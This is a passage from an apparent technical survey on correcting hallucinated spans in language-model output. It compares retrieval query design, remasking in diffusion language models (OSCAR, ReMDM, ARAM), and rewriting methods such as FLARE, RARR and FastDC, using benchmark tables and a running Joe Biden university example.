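Results differ most between searching with the text already written and searching with the sentence the model is about to write. The upcoming sentence names the fact the model needs, while the previous sentence often concerns something else. Using more of the earlier text did not help, as Jiang and colleagues found that exact match fell from 43.6 with the last 32 tokens to 39.0 with all the earlier text.

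Masking improves on the whole-sentence query by at most 2.2 points, a net gain of 11 correct answers on 500 questions, which could be due to chance. The gain is consistent with the Biden example, but these numbers alone are weak evidence that false words in the query do much harm. Searching with the unmasked sentence, including its errors, still worked far better than searching with the previous sentence.

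The gain may be small partly because masking leaves many errors in place. For these questions, FLARE searched when any token had a probability below 0.8 but removed only tokens below 0.4 from the query. If "Pennsylvania" has a probability of 0.5, it triggers a search and then stays in the query. Raising β to 0.6 would remove it, but would also remove more words that are merely hard to predict, such as "attended" in "Joe Biden attended".

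Masked sentences and generated questions performed about equally well as search queries. On ASQA-hint, a set of ambiguous questions that come with a hint about the ambiguity, exact match was 45.7 for masked sentences and 46.2 for generated questions. On WikiAsp, which asks for summaries of given aspects of a topic, both scored 53.4 on a measure of factual consistency. Generating questions takes an extra language model call for every doubtful phrase, so masking achieves similar results with less computation.

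### SARDI: searching with an unfinished draft

To search with a draft that is still changing, Jünger and colleagues use two confidence thresholds. A predicted word enters the search query if its confidence reaches the query threshold, $\tau_q$, and it becomes a permanent part of the answer if its confidence reaches the higher commit threshold, $\tau_c$. The procedure is:

1. Search with the user's question alone and put the best *K* passages in the model's input. The standard setting is *K* = 7.
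2. Have the model predict a token for every masked position, and record its confidence in each.
3. Fix every token whose confidence is at least $\tau_c$, usually 0.9 or 0.95. If there is none, fix the single most confident one, so that the answer always makes progress.
4. Build a new query from the user's question, the fixed tokens and the predictions whose confidence is at least $\tau_q$. Leave out the other positions.
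5. Search with this query and replace all the old passages with the new ones. Return to step 2 until no masks remain.

By default, $\tau_q = 0$, so every prediction enters the query. Suppose the model predicts "Pennsylvania" with confidence 0.5 while $\tau_c$ is 0.9. The word goes into the next search but not into the answer. If that search returns Joe Biden's biography, the model can predict "Delaware" at the next step, and "Pennsylvania" disappears from both the draft and the query.

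SARDI tests how well doubtful words work as a search query, but it retrieves before tokens are committed and cannot correct a flagged span in a finished draft. Once a token passes the commit threshold, SARDI never reopens it, even if a later search finds a passage that contradicts it.

The method is designed for questions that don't name everything the system must look up. Jünger and colleagues give the example of asking which city is home to the museum that displays the *Mona Lisa*. The system must find the museum before it can search for the city. They call an unnamed link like the museum a bridge entity.

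In one recorded run, the question is where the director of the film *Fight of the Tertia* died. The first search returns a passage that names the director, Erik Ode. The model fixes his name and leaves the place of death masked. In the second and final step, the search includes his name and returns his biography, from which the model fills in "Kreuth".

SARDI needs a model that writes out such intermediate facts, and Dream did not do so without further training. On 500 questions, only 1% of its outputs were correct and included the reasoning. Jünger and colleagues therefore fine-tuned it on step-by-step answers written by GPT-4o mini. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a left-to-right model of similar size, the same way. The two models then scored within a point of each other on 2WikiMultihopQA when each searched only once.

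### Why the least certain words help

Jünger and colleagues varied $\tau_q$ from 0 to 0.9 on four sets of questions. Accuracy was always highest at 0 or 0.1, where almost every guess enters the query, and generally fell as the query included fewer guesses. The table shows exact match with $\tau_c$ at 0.9. When $\tau_q$ is also 0.9, the query contains only the question and words that the model has already fixed, so the queries in the last two columns differ only in the guesses they include.

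| Questions | One search with the question | Repeated search, fixed words only | Repeated search, all guesses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 43.7 | 53.2 | 57.8 |
| HotpotQA | 39.9 | 44.1 | 48.5 |
| MuSiQue | 11.1 | 15.2 | 20.5 |
| SynthWorlds-SM | 14.4 | 17.2 | 21.1 |

Searching repeatedly adds 2.8 to 9.5 points, and the guesses add another 3.9 to 5.3. MuSiQue's questions also require several facts, and SynthWorlds-SM uses invented facts that a model cannot have memorised. On a fifth set, CofCA, which also uses invented facts, SARDI raised exact match only from 43.4 to 45.3. Both scores have a standard error of 1.6 points, so the gain may be noise.

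Searching with the guesses retrieves useful documents earlier. On 2WikiMultihopQA, when a quarter of the answer was complete, SARDI's current passages included 19 percentage points more of the needed documents than the passages retrieved by left-to-right models that searched at regular intervals. By the end of the answer, SARDI had no advantage over a left-to-right model that searched after every token.

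FLARE, by contrast, was more accurate when it removed uncertain words from the query. Both experiments used 2WikiMultihopQA, so question type alone cannot explain the different results. Several differences between the methods could be responsible.

Including the user's question in the query may keep the search on topic. SARDI's query always contains the question, whereas FLARE uses it only for the first search and then searches with the tentative sentence. In the Biden example, the question kept both Biden passages far ahead of the passage about the university. *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (2026) found a related effect in systems that search in several steps. When rewording the original question made the later queries drift in meaning, those queries missed needed documents. This finding makes the explanation plausible, but the ablations of Jünger and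 colleagues don't test it directly, because none of them removes the question from SARDI's query.

Keeping more passages makes ranking mistakes matter less. If the passage about Beau ranks first and the one about Joe ranks second, a system that keeps seven passages gets both. FLARE kept only two on 2WikiMultihopQA. But the number of passages cannot explain most of the difference in what the queries find. In the same experiments, SARDI's last query returned 66% of the needed documents with three passages per search, while FLARE's returned 32% with fifteen. Part of that gap comes from FLARE's design, since each of its queries aims at a single fact. The threshold comparison used seven passages throughout, so it is unknown whether $\tau_q = 0$ would still be best with one or two.

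Extra passages also don't guarantee better answers. When Pagadala and colleagues raised the number of results per search from five to twenty, their agents found 8.6 percentage points more of the documents that contained the answer, but accuracy changed by only half a point, well within the margin of error.

SARDI searches again at every step, so a wrong guess in the query affects the retrieved passages only until the model changes that guess. FLARE searches for a sentence once, rewrites it and moves on to the next. When SARDI searched at every fourth step instead of every step, its score fell by 6 points on 2WikiMultihopQA and 2 on HotpotQA and MuSiQue, and did not fall on CofCA. This is consistent with bad queries doing less harm when they are replaced sooner, but searching less often also delays useful names, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects. Between 83% and 90% of the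 passages stayed the same from one step to the next, so most searches changed only about one of the seven passages.

**The draft supplies missing names.** This explanation has the best support. Jünger and colleagues broke down the 2WikiMultihopQA results by type of question:

| Type of question | One search | SARDI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comparison of two things that the question names | 85.6 | 84.6 |
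| Comparison that first requires finding a bridge entity | 65.3 | 71.7 |
| Composition, such as where a film's director died | 16.6 | 45.3 |
| Inference from one relation to another | 14.0 | 37.5 |

SARDI helped greatly when the question left out a name, but not at all when it gave both names. *Decide Then Retrieve* (2026) reports a similar weakness in searching with only the question on HotpotQA, where many needed documents ranked twentieth or lower. It suggests that searching with model-written text may make up for this.

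Low confidence also means different things in FLARE and SARDI. FLARE writes a complete sentence from left to right, after earlier sentences have settled the names it depends on. If "Erik Ode" is already in the text, the next sentence can repeat his name with high confidence, and the uncertain word is the place where he died. Masking that word removes a guess at the answer and keeps the name the search needs. In SARDI's first steps, almost nothing is settled, so the director's name may have low confidence too. A strict query threshold would then remove the only word that could lead to the next document.

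The two findings are therefore compatible. A guess is useful when it names something that leads to the answer, as "Joe Biden" does by identifying whose biography to look for. It can be harmful when it is a guess at the answer itself, such as "Pennsylvania".

### FLARE with a smaller model

Jünger and colleagues also ran FLARE themselves, on the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B. They used exact match scores to compare it with a single search using the question and with a version that searched again after every token.

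| Questions | One search | FLARE | Search after every token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 44.5 | 46.6 | 58.8 |
| HotpotQA | 40.3 | 37.3 | 47.4 |
| CofCA | 41.0 | 32.4 | 41.2 |
| MuSiQue | 12.7 | 17.0 | 19.8 |
| SynthWorlds-SM | 16.5 | 15.7 | 20.4 |

FLARE scored lower than a single search on three of the five sets, though the difference on SynthWorlds-SM was smaller than its standard error. On 2WikiMultihopQA, it gained 2.1 points, compared with 11.6 in the original experiments with text-davinci-003.

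Jünger and colleagues' explanation is that errors build up from left to right. One wrong word early in the tentative sentence leads to others, and the resulting query fetches irrelevant documents. They argue that errors do not compound in the same way in SARDI because it predicts its tentative words in parallel. That holds within one step, but once SARDI makes a wrong word final, later predictions depend on that word too.

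The loss on CofCA fits this account. In the original FLARE, the model writes each tentative sentence after the first without any retrieved passages in its input. If the re-run did the same, the model had to guess at invented facts from memory, so its queries would have contained real-world details that the collection contradicts. A 7B model also stores fewer facts than text-davinci-003 and would make more wrong guesses on ordinary questions.

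The retrieval figures for 2WikiMultihopQA suggest another cause. Over all its searches, FLARE found 82% of the needed documents, almost the same as SARDI's 83%. But its last search returned only 27% of them, compared with 81% for SARDI. The original FLARE discards earlier passages whenever it searches again. If the re-run did so too, the model often wrote its conclusion without documents FLARE had already found. SARDI also replaces its passages, but its query still contains the question and the whole draft, so the next search tends to return the same documents.

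The re-run may also have used a different query. Jünger and colleagues describe their version as using low-confidence spans as queries, whereas the original FLARE removes the low-confidence words or asks a question about them. If their description is literal, their query is much closer to OSCAR's raw span, and the result would provide little evidence about the masked sentence. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe FLARE as searching with the tentative sentence, so it is unclear which form they ran.

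Left-to-right order alone doesn't explain the low scores either. The same Qwen model scored 58.8 on 2WikiMultihopQA when it searched after every token, close to SARDI's best score of 59.1. SARDI's advantage over a left-to-right model that searches often enough is mainly speed, since it took 0.56 seconds per question against 1.26.

For a finished draft with a flagged span, the most sensible query seems to be the user's question joined to the draft, with only the flagged words removed, but none of these experiments tests it. In the Biden example, this query would keep his name, the year 1965 and the Senate, and leave out "Pennsylvania". Under the simple word count above, the passage about Joe would score 7 and the one about Beau 6. The benefit would depend on the detector, since a flag that covers too much text would remove the name along with the error.

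## Refilling masked spans in diffusion language models

Once a system has evidence about a flagged span, a diffusion model can remask the span and predict it again. Standard decoding has no remasking step, so researchers had to add one.

### Why a written word stays

Diffusion time *t* runs from 1, where every position is masked, down to 0, where none is. Let $\alpha_t$ be the share of positions that should be visible at time *t*. When the model moves from *t* to the next time *s*, it fills each masked position with probability

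$$\frac{\alpha_s - \alpha_t}{1 - \alpha_t}.$$

A position that already holds a word always keeps it. If half the positions are visible now and the schedule requires 60% to be visible after the next step, each masked position has a one-in-five chance of getting a word.

Wang, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *Remasking Discrete Diffusion Models with Inference-Time Scaling*, trace this rule to how training corrupts text. Training replaces words with masks but never with other words, so any visible word in a training text is the original one. During generation, however, a visible word is only the model's earlier prediction.

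Their sampler, ReMDM, gives each written word a probability $\sigma_t$ of turning back into a mask. To stay on schedule, it fills the existing masks faster, with probability

$$\frac{\alpha_s - (1-\sigma_t)\,\alpha_t}{1 - \alpha_t}.$$

In the example above, if $\sigma_t = 0.1$, 45% of positions keep their words. Each position in the masked half is filled with probability 0.3, which adds 15% and gives the required 60%. The share of masks at each time is the same as before, so an ordinarily trained model can use the new sampler without further training.

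The basic version chooses words to remask at random. Another version stores the model's confidence $\psi$ in each word when it writes the word, and weights the choice by $e^{-\psi}$. Since $\psi$ lies between 0 and 1, this weighting favors low-confidence words only weakly, making the least trusted word at most 2.7 times as likely to be remasked as the most trusted.

Wang and colleagues applied ReMDM to LLaDA and tested it on TruthfulQA's 817 questions. The score, which measures how much more an answer's wording overlaps with correct answers than with plausible wrong ones, rose from 27.1 to 29.5. On Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, accuracy rose from 45.2% to 46.1%. Both gains are statistically significant but small, and the model had no retrieved evidence.

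### Learning which words to reopen

Later methods train the model to identify which words to regenerate. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Settle Too Early*, adapted LLaDA into a model called RemeDi, which has a second stack of layers that scores every position. At each step, RemeDi ranks all positions in the current block of text, keeps words at the highest-scoring ones and masks the rest. The number it keeps rises steadily until no masks remain. To train the second stack, the researchers masked part of each text and replaced up to a tenth of the visible words with random ones. The stack learned to score original words high and random ones low.

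A random word is much easier to spot than the name of a plausible but wrong university. PRISM, the method of Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Masked Diffusion for Provable Self-Correction*, trains on the model's own mistakes instead. The model fills some masks in a real text, and a small added component learns to predict whether each new word matches the original. The score for the word $y_i$ in a text *y* approximates

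$$g_i(y) = p(x_i = y_i \mid y \text{ with position } i \text{ masked}),$$

which is the chance that the word belongs there given everything around it. In "I eat a apple strudel", "a" gets a low score. In "I ___ to school", "school" may get a low score too, because many other words would fit. Kim and colleagues argue that remasking such a word does no harm. That is reasonable for free text, but many names also fit "Joe Biden attended the University of ___", and a model that resamples the right one without evidence may replace it with a wrong one.

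With the same training data, RemeDi's remask training beat ordinary fine-tuning by 0.5 points on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and by 2.6 points on the harder MATH-500. PRISM made LLaDA better at programming after fewer than 500 GPU-hours of fine-tuning. These results are weaker evidence about hallucination, because a false fact can be consistent with the rest of the text, while a wrong token in maths or code often conflicts with the tokens around it.

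### OSCAR's refill

ReMDM, RemeDi and PRISM remask while the model is still writing. OSCAR waits until its eight drafts are complete, and starts from the draft

$$n^* = \arg\max_n \sum_i \hat p_i\big(y_i^{(n)}\big),$$

where $y_i^{(n)}$ is the token at position *i* in draft *n*, and $\hat p_i$ is the share of drafts with that token. If five drafts have "Pennsylvania" and three have "Delaware", the first word earns a draft 0.625 at that position and the second earns it 0.375. Unless the rest of the text tips the balance, the correction starts from a draft with the wrong university. Choosing a draft in this way did not change the average F1, which stayed at 62.9.

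For a flagged span *s* that runs from position *a* to position *b*, OSCAR masks those positions and puts the retrieved passage $e_s$ and the user's question *q* in the prompt. The rest of the draft, $y^*_{\setminus s}$, is the frozen context. The refill aims for

$$\hat y_s = \arg\max_{y_{a:b}} \; p_\theta\big(y_{a:b} \mid y^*_{\setminus s}, [e_s; q]\big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. In words, it looks for the most probable wording of the gap, given the frozen text, the passage and the question. The model does not compare all possible wordings. It approximates the best one in eight denoising steps, the first in order of confidence and the rest in random order. Taken literally, the formula also freezes every other flagged span, so a draft with two errors would show the model the second error while it corrects the first.

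The evidence need not be text. A variant called VGR refills doubtful spans of image descriptions from visual evidence.

Shah and colleagues varied the number of refill steps. FactScore, the second measure in the table, is the share of a text's individual facts that a source supports. The amount of computation is relative to one ordinary run.

| Refill steps | F1 | Change in FactScore | Added time |
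| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 65.4 | +0.041 | 0.03× |
| 4 | 67.8 | +0.058 | 0.06× |
| 8 | 69.0 | +0.072 | 0.10× |
| 16 | 69.2 | +0.074 | 0.19× |

More steps probably help because the model predicts each word without knowing which other words it will fill in the same step. Wang and colleagues give the example of a sentence that could begin "They sell" or "She sells". If the model fills both words at once, it can produce "She sell". In the Biden draft, the widened gap covers eight words, "Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania and graduated". Eight steps can fill them one at a time, while two steps must fill four at once. Using more than eight steps should therefore help little with a gap of that size, which fits the small gain from sixteen.

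The other setting is how many tokens OSCAR adds on each side of a span. The last column shows how much hallucinated text the correction removed on RAGTruth.

| Tokens added per side | Minimum span length | F1 | Reduction in hallucinated spans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 65.8 | 28.4% |
| 1 | 3 | 67.4 | 35.2% |
| 2 | 3 | 69.0 | 41.1% |
| 3 | 3 | 68.3 | 45.8% |

The first row also changes the minimum length, so only the other three isolate the effect of widening. Adding a third token removes more hallucinated text but lowers F1, presumably because the model also rewrites more correct words. The F1 average includes CommonsenseQA, where OSCAR never changes anything, so this drop and the other F1 differences are 1.5 times as large when averaged over the other two question sets.

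Both sweeps seem to have tested refilling without any retrieved passage. At the default settings, F1 after correction was 68.9 on TriviaQA and 52.7 on HotpotQA. Their average, 60.8, matches what Shah and colleagues report elsewhere for OSCAR without retrieval. With a passage for each span, the average was 64.2. The best number of steps or width could therefore be different when the model has evidence to copy from.

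### Masking a word or replacing it

A diffusion model can also correct a word by overwriting it directly. LLaDA2.1, a 2026 successor to LLaDA, does this during generation. It replaces a written token when its top prediction for that position is a different token with a probability above 0.5.

*Remask, Don't Replace* (Yao, 2026) compares this with Token-to-Mask, which masks any earlier token whose current probability is below 0.7 after each step and leaves it for later steps to fill. It remasks each position at most three times, and masks no more than half of the eligible positions at once.

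In one example, the model has written "eat" instead of "take" in a sentence about medicine. It now gives "eat" a probability of 0.41 and "take" 0.25. Direct editing leaves the error in place because "eat" is still the top prediction, but Token-to-Mask replaces the word with a mask so that the model can predict it again. Masking also avoids inserting a wrong replacement, which would become context for the other words.

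Yao combined several detectors with both correction methods to separate the effect of which tokens are chosen from the effect of how they are corrected. CORE, an earlier method, looks for tokens whose probability depends heavily on a few words of context. The tests used LLaDA2.1-mini, a 16-billion-parameter model, on the 1,319 problems of GSM8K, where its accuracy without any correction was 86.58%.

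| Detector | Replace | Mask and refill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LLaDA2.1's own editing rule | 89.54 | 89.76 |
| CORE, every 8 steps | 87.11 | 88.86 |
| CORE, every 2 steps | 85.22 | 89.39 |
| Probability below 0.7 | 89.39 | 91.13 |

Masking solves more problems in every row, by between 3 and 55. With the probability detector, it solves 23 more but needs more than twice as many runs of the model. Part of the benefit may come from waiting to fill the masks. When Yao had the model fill each mask immediately, accuracy was 89.99%, between the two figures in the last row, though neither difference was statistically significant.

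The detector mainly saves computation. Random remasking reached 91.28% when Yao allowed it enough attempts, slightly above Token-to-Mask, but it took about five times as many model runs. Most remasked positions got the same token back, and only 1.2% changed at a threshold of 0.9. This is partly appropriate, since many of the tokens were right.

The results are much weaker for facts. On the 17,944 questions of TriviaQA, Token-to-Mask raised exact match from 53.18 to 53.24. The baseline was the model's own editing rather than no correction, but the result gives little reason to expect a model to recall a fact just because it gets another try.

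Training seems to matter too. LLaDA-8B-Base and Dream-7B, which have never been trained to correct themselves, showed no clear gain on GSM8K (+0.08 and −0.30 points). OSCAR's reported gain without retrieval is far larger, at 10.4 points of exact match on TriviaQA with a version of LLaDA-8B that also lacks such training. OSCAR compares eight drafts and refills whole spans, so both results can be right. Still, a gain of that size without new information is surprising enough to need independent replication.

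### When the right answer does not fit

Masking a span leaves a fixed number of positions, but the right answer may need more or fewer. Suppose the draft reads "Joe Biden attended Syracuse University and graduated in 1965", and the system masks only the flagged name, "Syracuse University". At one token per word, this leaves two positions, so the right answer, "the University of Delaware", cannot fit because it needs four.

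Widening the gap by two words on each side gives six positions, enough for "Biden attended the University of Delaware". The sentence then reads "Joe Biden attended the University of Delaware in 1965", which has the right university but loses the fact that he graduated.

An answer shorter than the masked span causes the opposite problem. If the draft gives "the University of Pennsylvania" as Biden's law school, the correct answer, "Syracuse University", leaves two positions to fill. The model might add "in Syracuse", which is true, but a detail added only to fill space can also be wrong.

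Newer models handle length mainly at the end of a text. RemeDi adds a block of masks, fills it, and repeats this until it produces an end marker, so a response can grow as long as needed. This doesn't create room in the middle of a finished draft. Huang and colleagues also show RemeDi inserting and deleting words by remasking. Because a block has a fixed number of positions, this presumably requires remasking neighbouring words so that they can shift. OSCAR keeps those words fixed, so it can only gain room by widening the masked span.

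Edit Flows, a 2025 design that Huang and colleagues cite, avoids the problem by building text through edit operations, including insertions and deletions. An ordinary masked model could more simply try gaps of several lengths and use the final check to choose among the results. Shah and colleagues don't describe this step. Their scores don't show how often a poorly sized gap spoils a correction, because most of the reference answers are only a few words long.

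### How hard the evidence pulls

Putting a passage in the prompt does not determine how much it should influence the refill, and can even make answers worse. In *Adaptive Guidance for Retrieval-Augmented Masked Diffusion Models*, Kim and Ye (2026) found that adding retrieved passages lowered LLaDA's exact match on HotpotQA from 15.7 to 6.5 but raised its score on TriviaQA from 27.7 to 44.8.

Their method, ARAM, has the model predict each masked token twice, once with the passages ($p_{\text{cond}}$) and once without ($p_{\text{prior}}$). It then combines the two predictions:

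$$p_\lambda(v) \propto p_{\text{cond}}(v)^{\lambda}\; p_{\text{prior}}(v)^{1-\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda = 0$ the passages have no effect, and with $\lambda = 1$ the result is ordinary retrieval. ARAM sets $\lambda$ separately for every token at every step:

$$\lambda = \lambda_{\max} \tanh\!\left(\beta\,\frac{\text{signal}}{\text{noise} + \epsilon}\right).$$

The signal measures how far the passages move the prediction:

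$$\text{signal} = \sum_v \big(p_{\text{cond}}(v) - p_{\text{prior}}(v)\big)\ln\frac{p_{\text{cond}}(v)}{p_{\text{prior}}(v)}.$$

The noise is the entropy of $p_{\text{cond}}$, which is high when the prediction is still uncertain given the passages. The constant $\beta$ sets the sensitivity, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A passage therefore gets a large weight if it changes the prediction a lot and leaves little uncertainty.

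Suppose that only two words are possible and that, without passages, the model gives "Delaware" 0.2 and "Pennsylvania" 0.8. With $\lambda_{\max} = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the settings that worked best for LLaDA, ARAM gives:

| Passages | "Delaware" with ordinary retrieval | λ | "Delaware" with ARAM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joe Biden's biography | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Mixed passages about Joe and Beau | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.21 |

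The clear passage corrects the error, and the confusing mixture has almost no effect. But the formula measures only how decisive a passage is, not whether it is true or about the right person. If the two names are swapped, the model starts out favouring "Delaware" at 0.8 and then takes the passage about Beau as clear evidence for "Pennsylvania". The value of $\lambda$ is again 0.65, and "Delaware" falls to 0.28.

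ARAM helped LLaDA a great deal and Dream only a little. These are the exact match scores:

| Model and questions | No retrieval | Ordinary retrieval | ARAM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaDA, TriviaQA | 27.7 | 44.8 | 67.7 |
| LLaDA, HotpotQA | 15.7 | 6.5 | 20.7 |
| Dream, TriviaQA | 36.7 | 72.7 | 74.4 |
| Dream, HotpotQA | 16.9 | 25.0 | 25.8 |

The share of questions that LLaDA got right without retrieval but wrong with it fell from 5.1% to 2.2%. When the retrieved passages were off-topic, exact match was zero with or without ARAM.

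At its best settings, ARAM only weakens the influence of retrieved passages compared with ordinary retrieval, because $\lambda$ never reaches 1, although Kim and Ye present the method as strengthening good evidence and weakening bad evidence. Raising $\lambda_{\max}$ to 2 cut LLaDA's average exact match from 24.9 to 13.9 in a test with $\beta = 1$. Weakening the passages' influence helped LLaDA even when they contained the answer, raising exact match from 24.2 to 41.7. Unreliable passages are therefore an unlikely explanation for the improvement. It is more likely that LLaDA copies too much of the text around the answer, which lowers exact match.

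### Copying and drift

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Potentials of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Diffusion Language Models*, found signs of such copying when they measured the share of an answer's words that also occur in the retrieved passages. On Natural Questions, a set of real user queries, the share was 81% for LLaDA and 85% for Dream, compared with 78% for Qwen2.5-7B and 70% for Llama 3 8B, both left-to-right models. On TriviaQA, however, LLaDA and Qwen2.5-7B were about level. The measure also counts words such as "the", which almost any two English texts share.

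The diffusion models' answers contained most of the right words along with many unnecessary ones. Asked when the Eiffel Tower was built, for example, a model might describe its structure before giving the date. Yu and colleagues call this response semantic drift. For an answer with sentences $s_1, \dots, s_n$, they define it as

$$\text{drift} = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\big(1 - \cos(s_i, s_{i+1})\big),$$

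where the cosine compares numerical representations of the meanings of two neighbouring sentences.

The formula compares sentences with each other, not with the question, so an answer that stays on the wrong subject throughout would score well. Left-to-right models also drift by this measure. LLaDA with its usual confidence-based decoding drifted less than all three left-to-right models on all six question sets.

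Their remedy, SPREAD, first fills the masks whose hidden states are most similar to the model's representation of the question, rather than those where the model is most confident. The answers' average precision rose from 32.7% to 37.7% for LLaDA. For Dream it rose from 41.1% to 53.8%, with the better of two standard strategies on each dataset as the baseline. Kim and Ye ran SPREAD themselves and also saw gains with LLaDA. With Dream, exact match was unchanged on Natural Questions and HotpotQA and rose by one point on TriviaQA, so the large improvement for Dream may depend on the measure or on how long the answers can be.

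Neither ARAM nor SPREAD has been tested on a gap inside a frozen draft. Drift should matter less there, since an eight-word gap leaves little room for it, and copying from the passage is useful if the passage contains the right name. ARAM's effect is harder to predict because both of the model's predictions would be conditioned on the frozen text. If that text favours "Pennsylvania", weakening the influence of the evidence could leave the error in place.

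## Rewriting flagged claims with left-to-right models and editors

Left-to-right models correct an error by writing the whole sentence or passage again, so the new wording can be as long as it needs to be. But the model also has to reproduce the correct words around the error. If the old text is in its input, the model can copy those words, but it can also copy the error. If the system leaves the old text out, the error has less influence, but the model has to recreate everything that was right.

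### FLARE: rewriting a sentence before the next one

FLARE corrects each sentence before it goes on:

1. It searches with the user's question and writes the first sentence with the retrieved passages in the input.
2. It drafts the next sentence from the question and the text so far, without any passages.
3. If every token in the draft reaches the probability threshold θ, it accepts the sentence and returns to step 2.
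4. Otherwise it searches for evidence, throws the draft away and writes the sentence again with the new passages in the input.
5. It accepts the second version and returns to step 2.

Let *x* be the question, $y_{<t}$ the text before sentence *t*, and $D_t$ the new passages. The draft and the second version are

$$\hat s_t = \text{LM}(x, y_{<t}), \qquad s_t = \text{LM}(D_t, x, y_{<t}).$$

The second formula omits the rejected draft $\hat s_t$, so the model cannot copy either the erroneous "Pennsylvania" or the correct year, 1965, from it. The model can still write "Pennsylvania" again if its weights favour the name or a passage contains it, and it has to get 1965 from its weights or the passages.

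FLARE does not apply its confidence threshold to the regenerated sentence, and it never revises a sentence it has accepted, so later sentences build on any error that remains.

On the 500 questions from 2WikiMultihopQA, Jiang and colleagues measured exact-match scores of 28.2 without retrieval, 39.4 with a single search and 51.0 with FLARE. The next-best method, which used manually written examples to prompt the model to generate follow-up questions, scored 47.8. On yes-or-no questions about common sense, a single search lowered accuracy from 72.9 to 68.6, while FLARE raised it to 77.3. FLARE beat a single search by only about one point on ambiguous questions without a hint and on summaries of a topic.

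FLARE brought no significant gain on two other tasks, conversation and ELI5. Replies in the conversation task averaged about 20 tokens and rarely needed several separate facts. ELI5 is a set of open-ended questions that call for long explanations, and a single search did not help much there either.

FLARE ran a search for 30% to 60% of sentences on average, depending on the task, so a ten-sentence answer required writing 13 to 16 sentences, including the rewrites. Each search also adds computation because the new passages go in front of the question, and a left-to-right model's internal results for each token depend on the tokens before it. A simple implementation therefore has to process the question and all the accepted text again after each search.

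### RARR: editing a finished text

RARR has no separate detector and checks the whole of a finished passage. Gao and colleagues built every language-model step by giving PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, a few worked examples:

1. PaLM writes questions that together cover the claims in the passage. It does this three times, and RARR pools the questions.
2. For each question, RARR searches Google, cuts the top five pages into snippets of four sentences, and keeps the most relevant snippet.
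3. PaLM writes down the answer that the passage implies and the answer that the snippet implies, and then decides whether they agree.
4. If they disagree, PaLM names the words that are wrong and writes a new version of the whole passage.
5. RARR moves on to the next question with the revised passage.

In the Biden draft, one question would be "Which university did Joe Biden attend?" The passage implies Pennsylvania and the biography implies Delaware, so PaLM would identify "the University of Pennsylvania" as the error and rewrite both sentences. If the question were when he entered the Senate, the passage and the biography would both give 1973, so the passage would not change.

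The editor's input contains the whole old passage, the question and the snippet. Having the editor name the wrong words before it rewrites the passage partly substitutes for a mask, because the diagnosis becomes part of the text that the model continues. Gao and colleagues found that this step kept the new version closer to the old one. The model can still change other words, so RARR also limits the size of an edit.

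A claim goes unchecked if none of the questions cover it. Gao and colleagues inspected 40 passages and found that the questions covered every aspect of the text in more than 80% of them.

The agreement check in step 3 matters because most snippets give no reason to change anything. When Gao and colleagues removed it in a test on PaLM's answers to Natural Questions, every snippet led to an edit. An automatic measure of attribution after editing fell from 54.9% to 50.6%, and the share of the original text preserved fell from 89.6% to 82.6%. With the check, RARR made no changes to 90% of the passages that the evidence already supported almost entirely.

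### FastDC: the same edits in less time

RARR is slow because it checks each question separately and regenerates the whole passage for every edit. *FastDC* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) speeds up a version of this procedure by reusing the text that does not change.

A left-to-right model normally needs one run for each token it writes. Checking a proposed continuation is quicker, because a single run gives the model's own prediction at every position. FastDC takes its proposals from text the model already has, mainly the old answer and the evidence. When the last four to eight tokens of the new version match a stretch of that text, FastDC proposes up to eight of the tokens that follow the match. The model keeps the proposed tokens up to the first one that differs from its own prediction, then continues with its own token.

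Suppose an old answer gives a museum's opening year as 1997 and the evidence gives 1998. FastDC proposes "in 1997 and is located in" from the old answer. The model accepts "in" but writes "1998" instead of "1997". After the model writes "and is located in", FastDC matches those words to the old answer and proposes "central Rome", which the model accepts. Without FastDC, the model would have written the same words one at a time, so the method doesn't make it more likely to keep the old wording.

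FastDC also speeds up the detector, which compares the answer with ten others to the same question. It shares computation between answers for as long as they begin with the same words, and stops generating them once the rest can no longer change the decision. During correction, it starts the next check early and repeats it if an edit has changed the text in the meantime. Li and colleagues measured the effect with Qwen2.5-14B on 256 HotpotQA questions and one graphics processor:

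| Measure | One-sentence answers | Answers of about 120 words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers per second | 2.44 → 3.78 | 0.68 → 0.83 |
| Mean time per question (seconds) | 11.4 → 7.5 | 46.6 → 38.0 |
| Total GPU time (seconds) | 147 → 94 | 428 → 318 |

Throughput therefore rose by a factor of 1.55 for short answers and 1.22 for long ones. Text reuse added little to the gain for short answers, because only 14.4% of them reached the correction stage. Of the long answers, 55.5% did, and 38.3% of the tokens in their edits matched the old answer. But text reuse lowered throughput for long answers by 16.1%, because checking several tokens at once slowed the other requests in the same batch. Li and colleagues then separated these requests during the attention step, where the model relates each token to earlier ones. This raised throughput by 35.7%, for a net gain of about 14% from the two changes.

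The quality test measures whether FastDC gives the same output as the slower system, not whether the corrections are true. On 256 further questions, with settings that make the arithmetic reproducible, every detector decision and every returned answer matched. With the usual settings, only 24.0% of the long answers matched word for word, but when the slower system was rerun on the same questions, only 22.5% to 26.9% of its long answers matched its own first run.

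### Masking and correcting a single claim

Another line of work removes the doubtful words from a claim before a model rewrites it. Thorne and Vlachos (2020), in *Evidence-based Factual Error Correction*, adopted this design because there were no large collections of false claims paired with corrections, though there were collections of claims paired with evidence, such as FEVER, which has about 185,000 claims based on Wikipedia. They masked words in these claims and trained T5, a model that reads one text and writes another, to restore the claim from the evidence. *Improving Factual Error Correction by Learning to Inject Factual Errors* (2023) adds that correctors of this kind usually train on claims that the evidence supports. The correctors learn to fill gaps from evidence without seeing any corrections, so when the false words in a claim are masked, they should replace them with what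 the evidence contains.

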